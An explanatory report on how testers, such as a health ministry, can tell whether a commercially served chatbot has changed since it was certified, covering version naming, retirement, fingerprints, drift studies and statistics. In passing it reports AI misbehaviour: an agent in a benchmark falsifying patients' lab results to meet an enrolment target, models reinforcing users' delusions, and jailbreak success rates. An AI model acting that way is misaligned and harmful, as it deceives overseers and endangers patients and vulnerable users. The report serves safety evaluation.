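If OpenAI had announced the retirement of the ministry's snapshot the day after the ministry issued its certificate, the snapshot could have been gone by July, halfway through the certificate's term. In practice, snapshots tend to last longer. The first GPT-5 snapshot, gpt-5-2025-08-07, is due to shut down on December 11, 2026, after sixteen months, and OpenAI scheduled gpt-4o-2024-05-13 to shut down after more than twenty-nine months. But at the start, a tester knows only that a snapshot will last at least as long as the notice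 period.

If a tester discovers that a snapshot gives dangerous advice and the provider uses the safety exception to withdraw it quickly, the public is better off, but nobody else can repeat the test. The recorded prompts and answers are then the only evidence left. The tester should keep them on its own machines, since providers retire tools as well as models. OpenAI, for example, scheduled the shutdown of its platform for storing and running evaluations for November 30, 2026.

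Google gives at least two weeks' notice before shutting down a preview model. It set a shutdown date of October 5, 2026 for one preview agent with the date 05-2026 in its name. According to Google's *Model versions*, a request for a retired model typically returns an error. This is inconvenient for developers, but it lets testers see that the old model is gone. Abraham and Bucknall report that for some of the Llama models Groq hosts, it automatically redirects requests for older names to newer variants, so someone repeating an old test could get an answer from a different model without any error.

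Retirement dates also differ between platforms. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on April 20, 2026, but Amazon's Bedrock service listed it for another 143 days. Cohere, a Canadian developer, retired one of its Command R models in September 2025, but Amazon kept serving it until August 2026. A tester who needs an old snapshot may find it on another platform, which will have its own filters and software around the model. OpenAI's sales team also offers some customers dedicated capacity after a model's shutdown date. A government could ask for this but would presumably have to pay.

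### The Silent Updates Scorecard

The most thorough survey of these practices is the Silent Updates Scorecard, the main part of Abraham and Bucknall's study. They scored nine companies that offer their own models through an API (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21) and seven hosts (Amazon Bedrock, Azure OpenAI, Google Vertex AI, Together AI, Groq, Fireworks and Replicate).

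The scorecard has 29 questions on topics such as version names, changelogs, retirement, safety evaluations and outside monitoring, plus four more for hosts. One author answered them from public documents and ordinary API access, using archived pages to reconstruct earlier versions when the current ones were not enough. The other author then checked whether the evidence, more than 270 entries, supported each score. When every company scored zero on a question, both authors searched for a counterexample.

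| What the scorecard asked about | Companies that had it |
|---|---|
| Versions or dates in model names | 9 of 9 |
| A documented way to pin a snapshot | 5 of 9 |
| A published map from each alias to its current snapshot | 2 of 9 |
| A public changelog | 8 of 9 |
| A changelog that flags changes relevant to safety | 2 of 9 |
| Disclosure of the snapshot behind the chatbot | 0 of 7 |
| Chatbot updates in the developers' changelog | 1 of 7 |
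| Published safety measurements | 7 of 9 |
| A safety evaluation that names a fixed snapshot customers can request | 1 of 9 |
| A public way to link an API answer to a safety evaluation | 0 of 9 |
| A usage policy tied to particular model versions | 0 of 9 |

The companies averaged 16.4 points out of a possible 37. OpenAI had the most, with 23, and Meta the fewest, with 8. Cohere scored a slightly higher percentage than OpenAI because the two questions about chatbots did not apply to it. Six companies restrict benchmarking in their terms, and Cohere forbids customers to benchmark its service.

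Six of the nine companies compare the safety of successive versions, and six document substantial new evaluations for major releases. Scores are low despite this testing because the companies do not link the published numbers to the model versions that customers can request.

OpenAI documented GPT-5 heavily, yet its system card does not specify which snapshot produced which safety scores. The card, about forty pages long, reports scores for several variants in each category of harmful request, under the names gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main. On the API, customers can request gpt-5-2025-08-07. An auditor who got different results from the API therefore could not tell whether OpenAI had tested something else. From December 11, the auditor will not be able to request gpt-5-2025-08-07 in the ordinary way.

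Anthropic came closest to a complete link. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.7 states that the company ran the evaluations on the final released snapshot, which customers can request by name. Even so, some of the dangerous-capability figures are the highest scores from several internal snapshots, including versions without safeguards. Those figures may be sensible as a worst case, but they do not describe the product customers get.

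Abraham and Bucknall still give Anthropic no credit for linking an API answer to an evaluation, because the model name returned with the answer is only the provider's claim. This standard is strict, since a tester who accepted that claim could match an Opus 4.7 answer to most of the published results, though not a GPT-5 answer. The zero in the table therefore combines two problems: most companies haven't published the link, and none has given outsiders a way to verify it. Better documentation would fix the first problem, but outsiders would still be unable to verify the link.

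The scorecard measures what the public can see, so, as Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge, a company may keep perfect internal records and still score badly. They did not have a second person score everything independently, so some of the smaller differences between companies may reflect one rater's judgement. For part of the study, Meta's API was open only as a preview or through a waiting list. The zeros are probably the most reliable results, since one good counterexample would have overturned any of them.

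*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a workshop paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, also found that none of 13 providers, seven developers and six hosts, published everything an outsider would need to connect a safety evaluation to the system in service. The missing information included the exact version the company had evaluated, a version label visible through the API, and an account of which changes lead to a new evaluation.

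The paper also reports four small experiments on live services. In one, behaviour differed between endpoints serving DeepSeek V3, and in another it differed between languages within a single service. A third repeated the same requests over 30 days with settings meant to remove randomness from the answers, and a fourth examined cases where a model redirects a risky conversation without refusing. The paper concludes that behaviour can vary with the type of response, the host, the language and the date, and that outsiders cannot attribute the variation to a particular cause when the service is not publicly tied to an evaluated version. The ministry would have the same problem with its June results.

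### OpenAI's fingerprint field

OpenAI labels some API answers with a short code, in a field called system_fingerprint, that identifies the system's configuration in more detail than a snapshot name does. OpenAI has advised developers to treat a new code as a sign that the system has changed. If the codes were stable, a tester could record the code with each answer and look for it again a year later.

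Ristea and Mavroudis tested this between March 11 and May 10, 2026. They sent the same prompt in batches of 100 requests to each of six OpenAI model names, four of them dated snapshots. Because the code can depend on the customer's settings, they kept these fixed, including the temperature (at zero, to minimise randomness) and the seed, a number that steers any remaining random choices. They also used a single American account and internet address. Any variation in the code should therefore have come from OpenAI's side. They collected 11,600 codes for each name, 69,600 in all.

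| Model name | Type of name | Different codes | Share of the most common code |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | Snapshot | 37 | 18.8% |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | Snapshot | 77 | 14.8% |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | Snapshot | 129 | 10.2% |
| gpt-4o | Alias | 137 | 10.4% |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | Snapshot | 163 | 8.4% |
| gpt-4.1 | Alias | 223 | 7.2% |

Even the most stable snapshot produced 37 codes in two months, or more than one new code every two days on average. If the ministry had agreed to withdraw its certificate whenever the code changed, it would probably have had to do so within a week.

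OpenAI has not published exactly what the code covers. A new code could reflect different hardware or a new version of the serving software while the weights stay the same, so the 37 codes may not represent 37 different models. OpenAI's faster software for GPT-5.2 was a change of roughly that kind. A code alone cannot show whether a change was material, and the logprob study found no changes at OpenAI's endpoints. Ristea and Mavroudis establish that the code is useless as a fixed reference, but not that the answers drifted.

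A tester could still have used the codes as a rough check on which snapshot an alias pointed to. The alias gpt-4o shared 121 codes with the August 2024 snapshot and none with the other two GPT-4o snapshots, which fits OpenAI's documentation of where the alias pointed at the time. The match was looser for gpt-4.1. The alias and its dated snapshot shared 156 codes, but another 67 appeared only under the alias. Because so many codes were rare, this could be chance, or OpenAI may have served the alias from some configurations that it did not use for the snapshot.

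OpenAI now marks the field as deprecated, and its newer interface, the Responses API, does not include it. Customers must use the Responses API if they want GPT-6 Astra to use tools, so a national tester studying the model as an agent gets no such code.

### Names made from the contents

Replicate, a hosting company, does better than this by identifying each model version with a content hash. If a tester publishes the hash with the results, a later tester can request exactly that version. If a customer uploads a modified model, it gets a new hash, and the old hash still points to the old model.

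Abraham and Bucknall write that an evaluator can use the hash to verify that the two versions are identical bit for bit. This slightly overstates the guarantee, because the evaluator sees only the model's answers, not its files, and Replicate could in principle serve something else under the old hash. Replicate would be breaking its own rule if it did so, whereas a provider that moves an alias is following its stated policy.

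OpenAI or Anthropic could publish a hash of a model's weights without giving the weights away, because nobody can reconstruct billions of numbers from one short string. Deciding what else to include would be harder. A hash of the entire served system might change as often as OpenAI's fingerprint codes, and would be about as useful as those codes. With separate hashes for the weights, the system prompt and the filters, a tester could see which part had changed, and the ministry could decide whether to ask its 500 medical questions again. Companies can disclose some of this information without a hash. Together AI lists the numerical precision at which it serves each model, but none of the other six hosts in the study does.

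## How much behaviour has changed, and how to tell a change from noise

A hash or a version label can show a tester that the served system is different, but not whether its advice has become worse. To find that out, somebody has to ask the same questions again and compare the answers. Most studies that do this compare two releases that the provider had announced as different, which shows how much an update can change a model's behaviour. Very few have tested one unchanged model name on two dates, as the ministry would in June. People often mistake comparisons of announced releases for proof that providers change models in secret, a confusion that goes back to the first well-known study.

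### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the answers of the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 to the same questions. The tasks included sensitive questions, opinion surveys, programming, the US medical licensing exam and mathematics. The mathematics results made the news. Asked whether a number was prime, GPT-4 was right 84.0 percent of the time in March and 51.1 percent in June, which is close to chance. Its accuracy at counting the "happy numbers" in a short interval fell from 83.6 to 35.2 percent. (A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of its squared digits eventually gives 1. For example, 13 becomes 1 + 9 = 10, and 10 becomes 1.) GPT-3.5 improved on both tasks.

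Much of the drop came from a change in how GPT-4 responded to an instruction in the prompts to think step by step. In March it followed the instruction, and its answers about primes averaged 638 characters. In June it did not, and typically wrote just "[No]". When Chen and colleagues left the instruction out, the March version scored 59.6 percent and the June version 51.0 percent. A tester who never included the instruction would have reported a drop of about 9 points instead of 33.

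When journalists asked in headlines whether ChatGPT was getting dumber, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023) that readers had mistaken a change in behaviour for a loss of capability. A capability is something a model can do when given a suitable prompt, while its behaviour is what it does in response to a particular one. Companies can change behaviour fairly cheaply by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on selected examples. In the programming test, for example, Chen and colleagues had counted how many answers ran without editing. The June version had begun to put extra text around its code, so even correct code could fail.

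The first version of the study also used only prime numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers (numbers that aren't prime) and concluded that no version was doing the arithmetic. GPT-4 had nearly always guessed "prime" in March and "composite" in June. However, the revised study includes 500 composites, and the March version still scores 84 percent.

The two teams probably reached different conclusions about the same fixed snapshot because they tested it on different composites. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from 1,000 to 20,000, where more than four in five composites are divisible by 2, 3 or 5. Narayanan and Kapoor used only products of two primes, both above 30. In March, GPT-4 could spot an even number but probably could not identify these harder composites.

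James Zou, who co-wrote the study, told Scientific American that it is very difficult to say in general whether either model was getting better or worse (*Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*). The study doesn't show a silent update either, because both versions were dated snapshots that customers could request by name. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) still makes the mistake of citing the programming result, a fall from 52 to 10 percent, as drift "without any version change".

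Narayanan and Kapoor were right about capability, but a certificate like the ministry's covers behaviour. If a parent asks about a feverish infant and gets a useless one-word answer, it hardly helps that another prompt would have produced a better one.

### One name, two months apart

Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) come closest to the ministry's problem in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*. They tested how ChatGPT responds to people who are sliding into delusion or conspiracy theories, using 14 opening messages. One user thinks the elevators stop on whatever floor he has in mind, and another suspects that vaccine contracts hide something. After the opening message, a different model, Kimi K2, played a trusting user for 20 turns. They ran each opening with GPT-4o and GPT-5, in the app and over the API, for 56 conversations in all.

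To test the app, research assistants copied the messages by hand into ChatGPT on new paid accounts. The API requests went to chatgpt-4o-latest and gpt-5-chat-latest, the aliases for the models in ChatGPT. Two assistants and GPT-5 graded each answer. They looked for four harmful behaviours (flattery, escalation, reinforcing a delusion and harmful advice) and four helpful ones (pushing back, calming the user, changing the subject and suggesting outside help), and gave each instance a strength from 1 to 3. The table shows the human graders' average total per answer, with the standard error in brackets as a measure of how much each average could easily vary by chance.

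| Model and access | Harmful behaviour | Helpful behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, API | 12.70 (1.48) | 0.29 (0.07) |
| GPT-4o, app | 7.40 (1.33) | 2.39 (0.72) |
| GPT-5, API | 1.95 (0.65) | 5.05 (0.80) |
| GPT-5, app | 2.26 (0.42) | 3.22 (0.66) |

GPT-4o behaved much worse over the API than in the app. The gap in harmful behaviour is about 2.7 times its own standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. GPT-4o also scored 40 times as high in the app for suggesting outside help. For GPT-5, the gap in harmful behaviour is well within the noise, and the gap in helpful behaviour is weak evidence of a difference at best. If GPT-5 differed at all, it did better over the API. A ministry therefore can't estimate how a model behaves in the app by adjusting its API results by a standard amount.

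OpenAI's routing of sensitive ChatGPT conversations may explain part of the GPT-4o result, because some of the "GPT-4o" answers in the app may have come from a newer model. Kirgis and colleagues saw no indication that the routing applied over the API.

The app conversations also revealed a change that a test of single questions would miss. GPT-4o and GPT-5 suggested outside help about equally often overall, but GPT-4o did so most often around the fourth turn and less and less after that, while GPT-5 did so more often as the conversation went on. GPT-5's pattern is clearly better for someone in a worsening crisis.

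To look for change over time, Kirgis and colleagues compared their API results from early October 2025 with those of SpiralBench, the public test on which they had modelled their own. SpiralBench had tested the same two aliases in mid-August, soon after GPT-5's launch. They kept the 14 openings that both tests used and relied on GPT-5's grades. In August, gpt-5-chat-latest showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour. In October the ratio was about as lopsided the other way. (The human graders, who saw only the October conversations, put it at about 2.6 to 1.)

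Kirgis and colleagues go too far in concluding that behaviour can change dramatically "despite the model, product, interface and version remaining the same". OpenAI's documentation said that gpt-5-chat-latest pointed to whichever GPT-5 snapshot ChatGPT was then using, so nobody had promised that the version would be the same in October. If the October conversations took place after OpenAI's October 3 update for people in distress, they are also the kind of conversation in which that update should have changed the model's behaviour.

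The two runs may also have differed in other ways. SpiralBench graded nine behaviours and Kirgis and colleagues eight, so the judge's instructions were probably not identical. The October requests went through OpenRouter, a company that passes requests on to providers, and the August ones may have taken another route, which can affect the responses. *The name is not the model* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, compares two routes to a model under one name. About one refusal in ten on one route cited a "STRICT REFUSAL" rule that was not in the logged prompt, while no refusals on the other route did.

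However, chatgpt-4o-latest scored about the same in August and October, and a change of judge or route would probably have moved its scores too. The reversal in GPT-5 is therefore probably real, and OpenAI's dated update is the most likely cause. That makes it poor evidence of a secret change. It is still good evidence that an alias's behaviour can go from bad to good within two months, and presumably from good to bad.

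Chance can also look like a silent update. Chishti and colleagues tried 25 programming prompts on several Claude models in the web app. A database function written by Sonnet 4 passed all their tests one day and failed one the next, which they took as a sign of silent changes to the infrastructure. But they also found that some prompts passed in one run and failed in another, with no sign of a change in between. That variation could by itself explain the single failure on the second day.

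There is little firm evidence about how much a model's behaviour changes while its name stays the same. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* reports a 30-day experiment that found variation but could not identify its cause. Tests based on token probabilities, such as the one by Chauvin and colleagues, can detect very small changes but don't measure whether anyone gets worse advice.

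### From one release to the next

Announced releases are easier to study, and some companies publish their own comparisons. Abraham and Bucknall point to Google's report on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which gives the changes in refusals and safety scores since Gemini 3 Pro, and to xAI's report on Grok 4.1, which corrects an error in its earlier figures. Two outside studies ran the same tests on older and newer models from several companies, and neither found that newer models are reliably safer.

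*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) tested four models, and later four newer or larger ones, with the same 726 prompts, which 26 professional testers had written to provoke harmful answers. Half the prompts were text only, and half also included a picture. People then rated the answers, producing 82,256 ratings. The share of prompts that provoked a harmful answer rose from 19 percent for GPT-4o to 27 percent for GPT-5, and from 9 percent for Claude Sonnet 3.5 to 19 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. It fell from 62 to 55 percent between two Pixtral models from the French company Mistral, and from 39 to 34 percent between two Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

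The rise from GPT-4o to GPT-5 came entirely from prompts with pictures, where the rate tripled from 9 to 27 percent. With text alone, the rate fell from 30 to 26 percent, so a tester who sent only text would have reported a small improvement. These figures, from the appendix, fit the changes that Ford and colleagues report, but the main text elsewhere gives lower rates for GPT-4o of 7 percent with pictures and 4 percent without.

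The raters changed too, from 17 in the first round to 12 in the second. A stricter panel would make every newer model look worse, but two families got worse and two got better, so strictness alone can't explain the pattern. The newer GPT and Claude models also refused far less often. This drop in refusals, which many users with harmless questions would welcome, may account for some of the rise in successful attacks.

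*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tests models that carry out tasks on a computer. In each of 40 scenarios, the model has a target that it can't meet honestly. In one, it must invite at least 50 eligible patients a day to join a clinical trial, but only 30 qualify. One model rewrote the lab results of the 25 who didn't. Each scenario has two versions, one that demands the target and one that only makes it attractive, so each model is run about 80 times. A panel of other models judged whether the tested model had broken the rules on purpose. The current version of the study covers nine pairs of older and newer models.

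| Family | Older and newer model | Misbehaviour, older | Misbehaviour, newer | Change clear of chance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 4.1, 4.20 | 40.0% | 62.8% | Yes |
| GPT | 5.1, 5.5 | 6.3% | 21.2% | Yes |
| Qwen, small | 3-30B, 3.6-27B | 39.2% | 43.8% | No |
| Kimi K2 | 0905, 2.6 | 32.5% | 33.8% | No |
| Claude Opus | 4.5, 4.7 | 1.3% | 0.0% | No |
| GLM | 4.6, 5.1 | 30.4% | 25.0% | No |
| MiniMax M | 2, 2.7 | 42.5% | 35.9% | No |
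| Qwen, large | 3-Max, 3.6-Max-Preview | 35.4% | 28.8% | No |
| Gemini Pro | 3.0, 3.1 | 55.6% | 43.8% | No |

Misbehaviour rose in four of the nine families, but only Grok and GPT rose by more than chance would explain. The rise for Kimi and the fall for Claude each amount to a single run. The GPT result is more worrying, because bad runs rose from 5 to 17. The average severity of misbehaviour fell by more than chance would explain in GLM, MiniMax and Gemini.

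These figures show that a certificate for one release shouldn't pass automatically to the next. Li and colleagues warn against reading them as rates of misconduct in real use, because the scenarios are artificial and no person checked the judges' scores. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (2026) offers a proof that tests of a model's answers alone can't reliably establish whether it will stay safe after an update.

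### Testing a model against itself

Even an unchanged model gives different answers when asked the same question twice, because it usually picks its words partly at random. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, compares the problem to weighing the same object twice on a laboratory scale before trusting the scale.

Kaplan calls his equivalent a null test. The tester puts every question to the same model in two separate rounds and compares the scores. Any difference is noise, because the model hasn't changed. Kaplan did this with 40 versions and settings of two small open-weight models, using questions about whether a model would seek more power or resources than its task required. The differences averaged near zero, but the two rounds were typically about 3 percentage points apart. Someone who tested in January and June without a null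 test could easily have reported a 3-point difference as drift.

The ministry should therefore send its 500 prompts twice in January, preferably on different days. Kaplan found that unchanged models' scores differed by up to about 3 points from one rented server to another. Two rounds a few minutes apart might reach the same machines and make the noise look smaller than it is. There is a small risk that the provider updates the system between rounds, but it seems worth taking.

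It also helps to use the same prompts each time and compare them one by one. Otherwise, a harder set of questions in June could look like a worse model. *RADE* (2026) proposes a simple statistic for such paired comparisons:

*D* = the probability that *g*<sub>old</sub>(*x*) ≠ *g*<sub>new</sub>(*x*)

Here *x* is a request, *g* is the type of outcome, such as an answer or a refusal, and *D* is the share of requests whose outcome changed. Suppose the chatbot passes 450 of the ministry's 500 prompts in both January and June, but 30 of the January passes became failures and 30 of the January failures became passes. The pass rate is unchanged, but *D* is 60 out of 500, or 12 percent. The ministry will want to know about this change if most of the 30 new failures are about infants.

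An unchanged model also produces some switches, so the ministry should compare the 12 percent with the switches between its two January rounds. Kaplan notes that in the 2023 study, models gave different answers to 2.8 and 7.0 percent of repeated questions, whereas 67.6 percent of GPT-4's answers about happy numbers changed between March and June. *D* would also not count a change from a right dose to a wrong one if the outcome type is "answer" both times, so someone still has to grade the content.

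### When the grader changes

Many testers use a language model as a judge because human judges are slow and expensive. This adds a second source of error. If the judge is an API-served model, its provider may update it between two rounds, and the tested chatbot will then appear to have changed. *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem* (2026) reports that editing the judge's instructions can also shift a study's conclusions.

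*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes a check that the ministry could adopt cheaply. The ministry would set aside, say, 100 of January's answers with the doctors' grades and have the judge grade them again in June. The answers are the same, so if the judge's grades differ from January's, the judge has changed. If the judge gives the old answers the same grades as before but gives the new ones lower grades, the chatbot has probably changed.

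A mediocre judge may be good enough to detect change. Kaplan points out that its biases largely cancel if it applies them equally to both rounds. When his judge scored 600 answers twice, it gave the same label 98.5 percent of the time. The judge accounted for only 2 to 16 percent of the variability in his main comparisons, and the models' randomness accounted for most of the rest. In his setting, adding questions would have improved precision far more than using a better judge. However, a judge that can't recognise a dangerous dose will miss it in both rounds.

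Human graders need checking too. The two assistants in the study by Kirgis and colleagues agreed only moderately. The correlation between their grades was 0.41 across all behaviours (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none), and each agreed somewhat more with GPT-5 than with the other. On harmful advice, the category closest to the ministry's concern, the correlation between the two assistants was only 0.09. Doctors with clear instructions should do better, but the ministry should have two of them grade some of the same answers before it relies on their grades.

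### How many prompts the ministry needs

Suppose the ministry adds a second set of prompts that the chatbot should refuse, such as requests for help with hiding an overdose. In January it refuses 95 percent of them. The ministry wants to notice if the rate falls to 90 percent, which would double the number of dangerous answers.

It first has to decide how often it is willing to be wrong. By convention, a tester accepts a 5 percent chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and wants an 80 percent chance of noticing a real change of the chosen size (its "power"). If *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> are the old and new rates, the number of independent prompts needed in each round is approximately

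*n* = 7.85 × [*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)] / (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>2</sub>)²

The factor 7.85 comes from the two conventions. For a fall from 95 to 90 percent, the bracket is 0.0475 + 0.09 = 0.1375 and the squared difference is 0.0025, so the ministry needs about 430 prompts per round. With only 100 prompts, it would miss the change almost three times out of four.

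| Change to detect | Independent prompts per round |
|---|---|
| Refusals fall from 95% to 90% | about 430 |
| Refusals fall from 95% to 92% | about 1,060 |
| Failures rise from 0.4% to 0.9% | about 4,000 |
| Failures rise from 0.1% to 0.3% | about 7,800 |

The change in the last row is the hardest for a health ministry to detect. Advice that could kill someone may be very rare, but a rise from 1 in 1,000 answers to 3 in 1,000 would matter a great deal in a country where millions use the chatbot. A 500-prompt test would find no failures about 61 percent of the time at the old rate, and still about 22 percent of the time at the new one. If a doctor takes two minutes per answer, grading 7,800 answers takes 260 hours, and the ministry has to do this twice, once for each version. It would do better to have a model screen the answers first, or to concentrate on the kinds of question most likely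 to produce dangerous advice.

Pairing each prompt's results from before and after a change can reduce the number of prompts needed. Suppose that 6 percent of prompts switch from a refusal to an answer and 1 percent switch the other way, so the refusal rate falls by 5 points. A test that counts only the switches needs about 220 prompts, compared with 430 without pairing. The saving depends on how consistent the model is, which the null test will show.

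Translating or rewording questions can increase the number of prompts needed. If the ministry writes 50 questions and translates each into ten languages, the resulting 500 prompts are not independent, because a model that misunderstands a question in one language may well misunderstand it in others. Kaplan, who used six paraphrases of each question, found that this overlap could triple the variance of a comparison. At worst, the ministry would need about 1,300 prompts instead of 430. It would also need enough prompts in each language to draw conclusions about that language separately.

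An overall average can hide a large change in one kind of behaviour. In Kaplan's preliminary run, a deliberately harmed model scored an average of only 2.6 points lower across seven kinds of behaviour, which was within the noise. But its score on one of them, seeking resources and power for itself, fell by about 18 points. The ministry should therefore check its most important topics separately, and choose them before the test. If it looks through dozens of topics afterwards, it will probably find one where the score fell by chance.

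Frequent testing also raises the risk of false alarms. If each test has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, twelve monthly tests could produce at least one in as many as 46 percent of years in which the model does not change. The method in *Who Drifted* is "anytime-valid", meaning that its error rate holds however often the tester checks the results.

Suppose the refusal rate is 95 percent in January and 94 percent in June, with 500 independent prompts in each round. The difference is well within the noise, but that doesn't show that nothing has changed. Kaplan recommends stating how large the change could still be. He takes the 90 percent confidence interval around the measured difference, which runs from a fall of 3.4 percentage points to a rise of 1.4, and reports the larger of these two changes as a bound. The ministry could then say that the rate had probably moved by no more than 3.4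 points. If its rules allowed a change of at most 2 points, the ministry couldn't conclude from this test that the chatbot still complied. Showing that would take about 2,000 prompts per round, even if the chatbot hadn't changed.

### A shift that reasoning hides

A tester can do all of this correctly and still miss a change because of one setting. Many current models can reason, meaning they write out intermediate steps before answering. Kaplan fine-tuned a small reasoning model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 6,000 medical questions and answers. He varied the share of subtly harmful answers across several versions and compared them with a version trained only on correct answers.

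On the questions about seeking power and resources, the version trained on three-quarters harmful answers scored within about 3 points of the version trained on correct advice when reasoning was on. With reasoning off, the same weights scored 30 points lower. On medical questions outside its training data, it gave harmful answers 2 percent of the time with reasoning on and 42 percent with reasoning off. The true rates are probably higher, because the judge recognised only 77 percent of answers known to be harmful.

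A few sentences of reasoning hid most of the change. In a separate run, 256 tokens of reasoning cut the shift from 21 points to 5, even though the model had usually not finished. Kaplan isn't sure why. The harmful examples contained no reasoning, so they may have mainly changed how the model answers without it. Reasoning may also restore some of the effect of the model's original safety training. He found little sign that the model formed a harmful plan while reasoning and then concealed it.

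Providers and app developers often change how much a model reasons to save money or reduce waiting time, as Anthropic did when it lowered the default effort in Claude Code. If the ministry tests over the API with full reasoning while the app uses less, it could pass a chatbot that gives the public worse advice than the tested version did. Where the API allows it, the ministry should test with reasoning on and off and report both results.

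But Kaplan's study is small. He deliberately harmed two open-weight models and did not test any provider's update. Nobody knows yet whether reasoning hides a shift as well in the much larger commercial models, or how often an ordinary update causes one.

### A record that others can rerun

Scientists have the same problem as the ministry when they publish results about commercial models. *Position: ICML Should Treat Hosted LLM APIs as Versioned Dependencies* (2026) proposes that ICML, a leading machine learning conference, require a small "drift-audit artifact" with any paper whose main claims depend on such a model. The artifact would contain a few test prompts whose results should stay the same, a machine-readable account of how the authors obtained their results, and a script that reruns the prompts at limited cost.

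The first part needs properties that are easy to check automatically. The ministry might include 30 requests that the chatbot must always refuse, and 20 where it must tell the user to call an ambulance. Anyone could run these 50 prompts in a few minutes. A failure would be a reason to repeat the full test, though it wouldn't prove that the certificate was out of date.

For the full test, the record has to be detailed enough for a stranger to repeat it and understand any difference. Kaplan's advice and the doubts about the August and October runs of ChatGPT suggest what it should contain:

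- The exact text of every prompt and system prompt, with a note of which prompts are translations or rewordings of the same question.
- The model name requested and the name returned, the time of each request, the app or endpoint, any company in between, and the type and region of the account.
- The settings, including temperature, reasoning, length limits and tools, and what the tester did about unfinished answers.
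- Every answer in full, including refusals, error messages and notices that another model had stepped in.
- The grading instructions, the individual grades, the exact version of any AI judge, and its results on the old answers.
- The results of the null test, the smallest change the test could reliably detect, and the code for the calculations.

The rule about unfinished answers matters. In his main experiments, Kaplan discarded answers that ran out of space and asked again. A later experiment suggested that this had hidden part of the shift, because the longest attempts were somewhat more likely to go wrong. Storing full answers is also useful. Kaplan had kept every reply, so he could apply a second judge to his old results.

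If the ministry published everything, a provider could train its model on the questions, deliberately or by collecting them from the web. *RADE* recommends testing each update on both a fixed set of prompts and a fresh one. The ministry could publish the 50 automatic checks, keep most of its fixed set private for comparisons over time, and write some new questions for every round. If the chatbot keeps doing well on the old questions but does worse on new ones of similar difficulty, the provider may have tuned it to the old questions. Other governments could rerun the private set under a confidentiality agreement.

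## Detecting an unannounced change from outside

The ministry can't ask doctors to grade 500 answers every week, and if it waits until June, it may learn of a February change four months late. It can instead regularly collect new answers and check only whether they come from the same source as January's. This needs no doctors, because nobody has to judge whether the answers are good. If the source differs, the ministry repeats the full test.

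### The two-sample problem

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a two-sample problem, a standard task in statistics: given two collections of measurements, decide whether both came from the same distribution. A language model gives every possible answer *y* to a prompt *x* a certain probability. Call this probability *P*(*y* | *x*) for the endpoint in January and *Q*(*y* | *x*) for the same endpoint later. The tester can't see *P* or *Q*, only samples of the answers, and starts from the assumption that nothing has changed:

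*P*(*y* | *x*) = *Q*(*y* | *x*) for every test prompt *x* and every answer *y*

The tester rejects this assumption if the two collections differ by more than chance would explain.

If the developer has published the weights, the tester can run a trusted copy and compare the endpoint with that instead of with the January answers. This can expose a host that served the wrong model from the first day, which a comparison with the endpoint's own earlier answers would miss. But outsiders have no copy of closed models such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude, so for these they usually have to rely on the endpoint's earlier answers.

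### Why an unchanged model gives different answers

Random word choice explains only part of the variation in an unchanged model's answers. Identical requests often get different answers even at temperature zero, where a model should always take the most probable token. *Same Prompt, Different Answer* reports 4,104 experiments on eight models at temperature zero with fixed seeds. Models behind an API reproduced their own output only 22.1 percent of the time, compared with 95.6 percent for models running locally.

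Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of this variation to rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is rounded away when added to such a large number, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes requests from many users in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. A user's answer can therefore depend on how busy the service is.

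The company asked a Qwen model 1,000 times, at temperature zero, to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". With software that always adds numbers in the same order, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test, however, this software took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26, and most providers have so far had little reason to accept such a delay.

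A tester learns almost nothing by comparing one answer from January with one from June. The methods below collect many answers at each date and check whether the answers differ more between the dates than within each date.

### Model Equality Testing

Model Equality Testing needs only a model's text output. In their main experiments, Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts, each containing a fragment of a Wikipedia article for the model to continue. They collected about 250 answers from each source, an average of ten per prompt. Each answer was up to 50 tokens long.

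The test then compares answers to the same prompt in pairs. The similarity of two answers is the number of positions at which they have the same token. From these similarities the tester computes a distance between the two collections, a version of a statistic known as the maximum mean discrepancy:

*D* = (average similarity within January) + (average similarity within June) − 2 × (average similarity between January and June)

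Suppose two January answers match at 12 positions on average, two June answers also match at 12, and a January answer and a June answer match at only 9. Then *D* is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. If the model hadn't changed, *D* should be close to zero.

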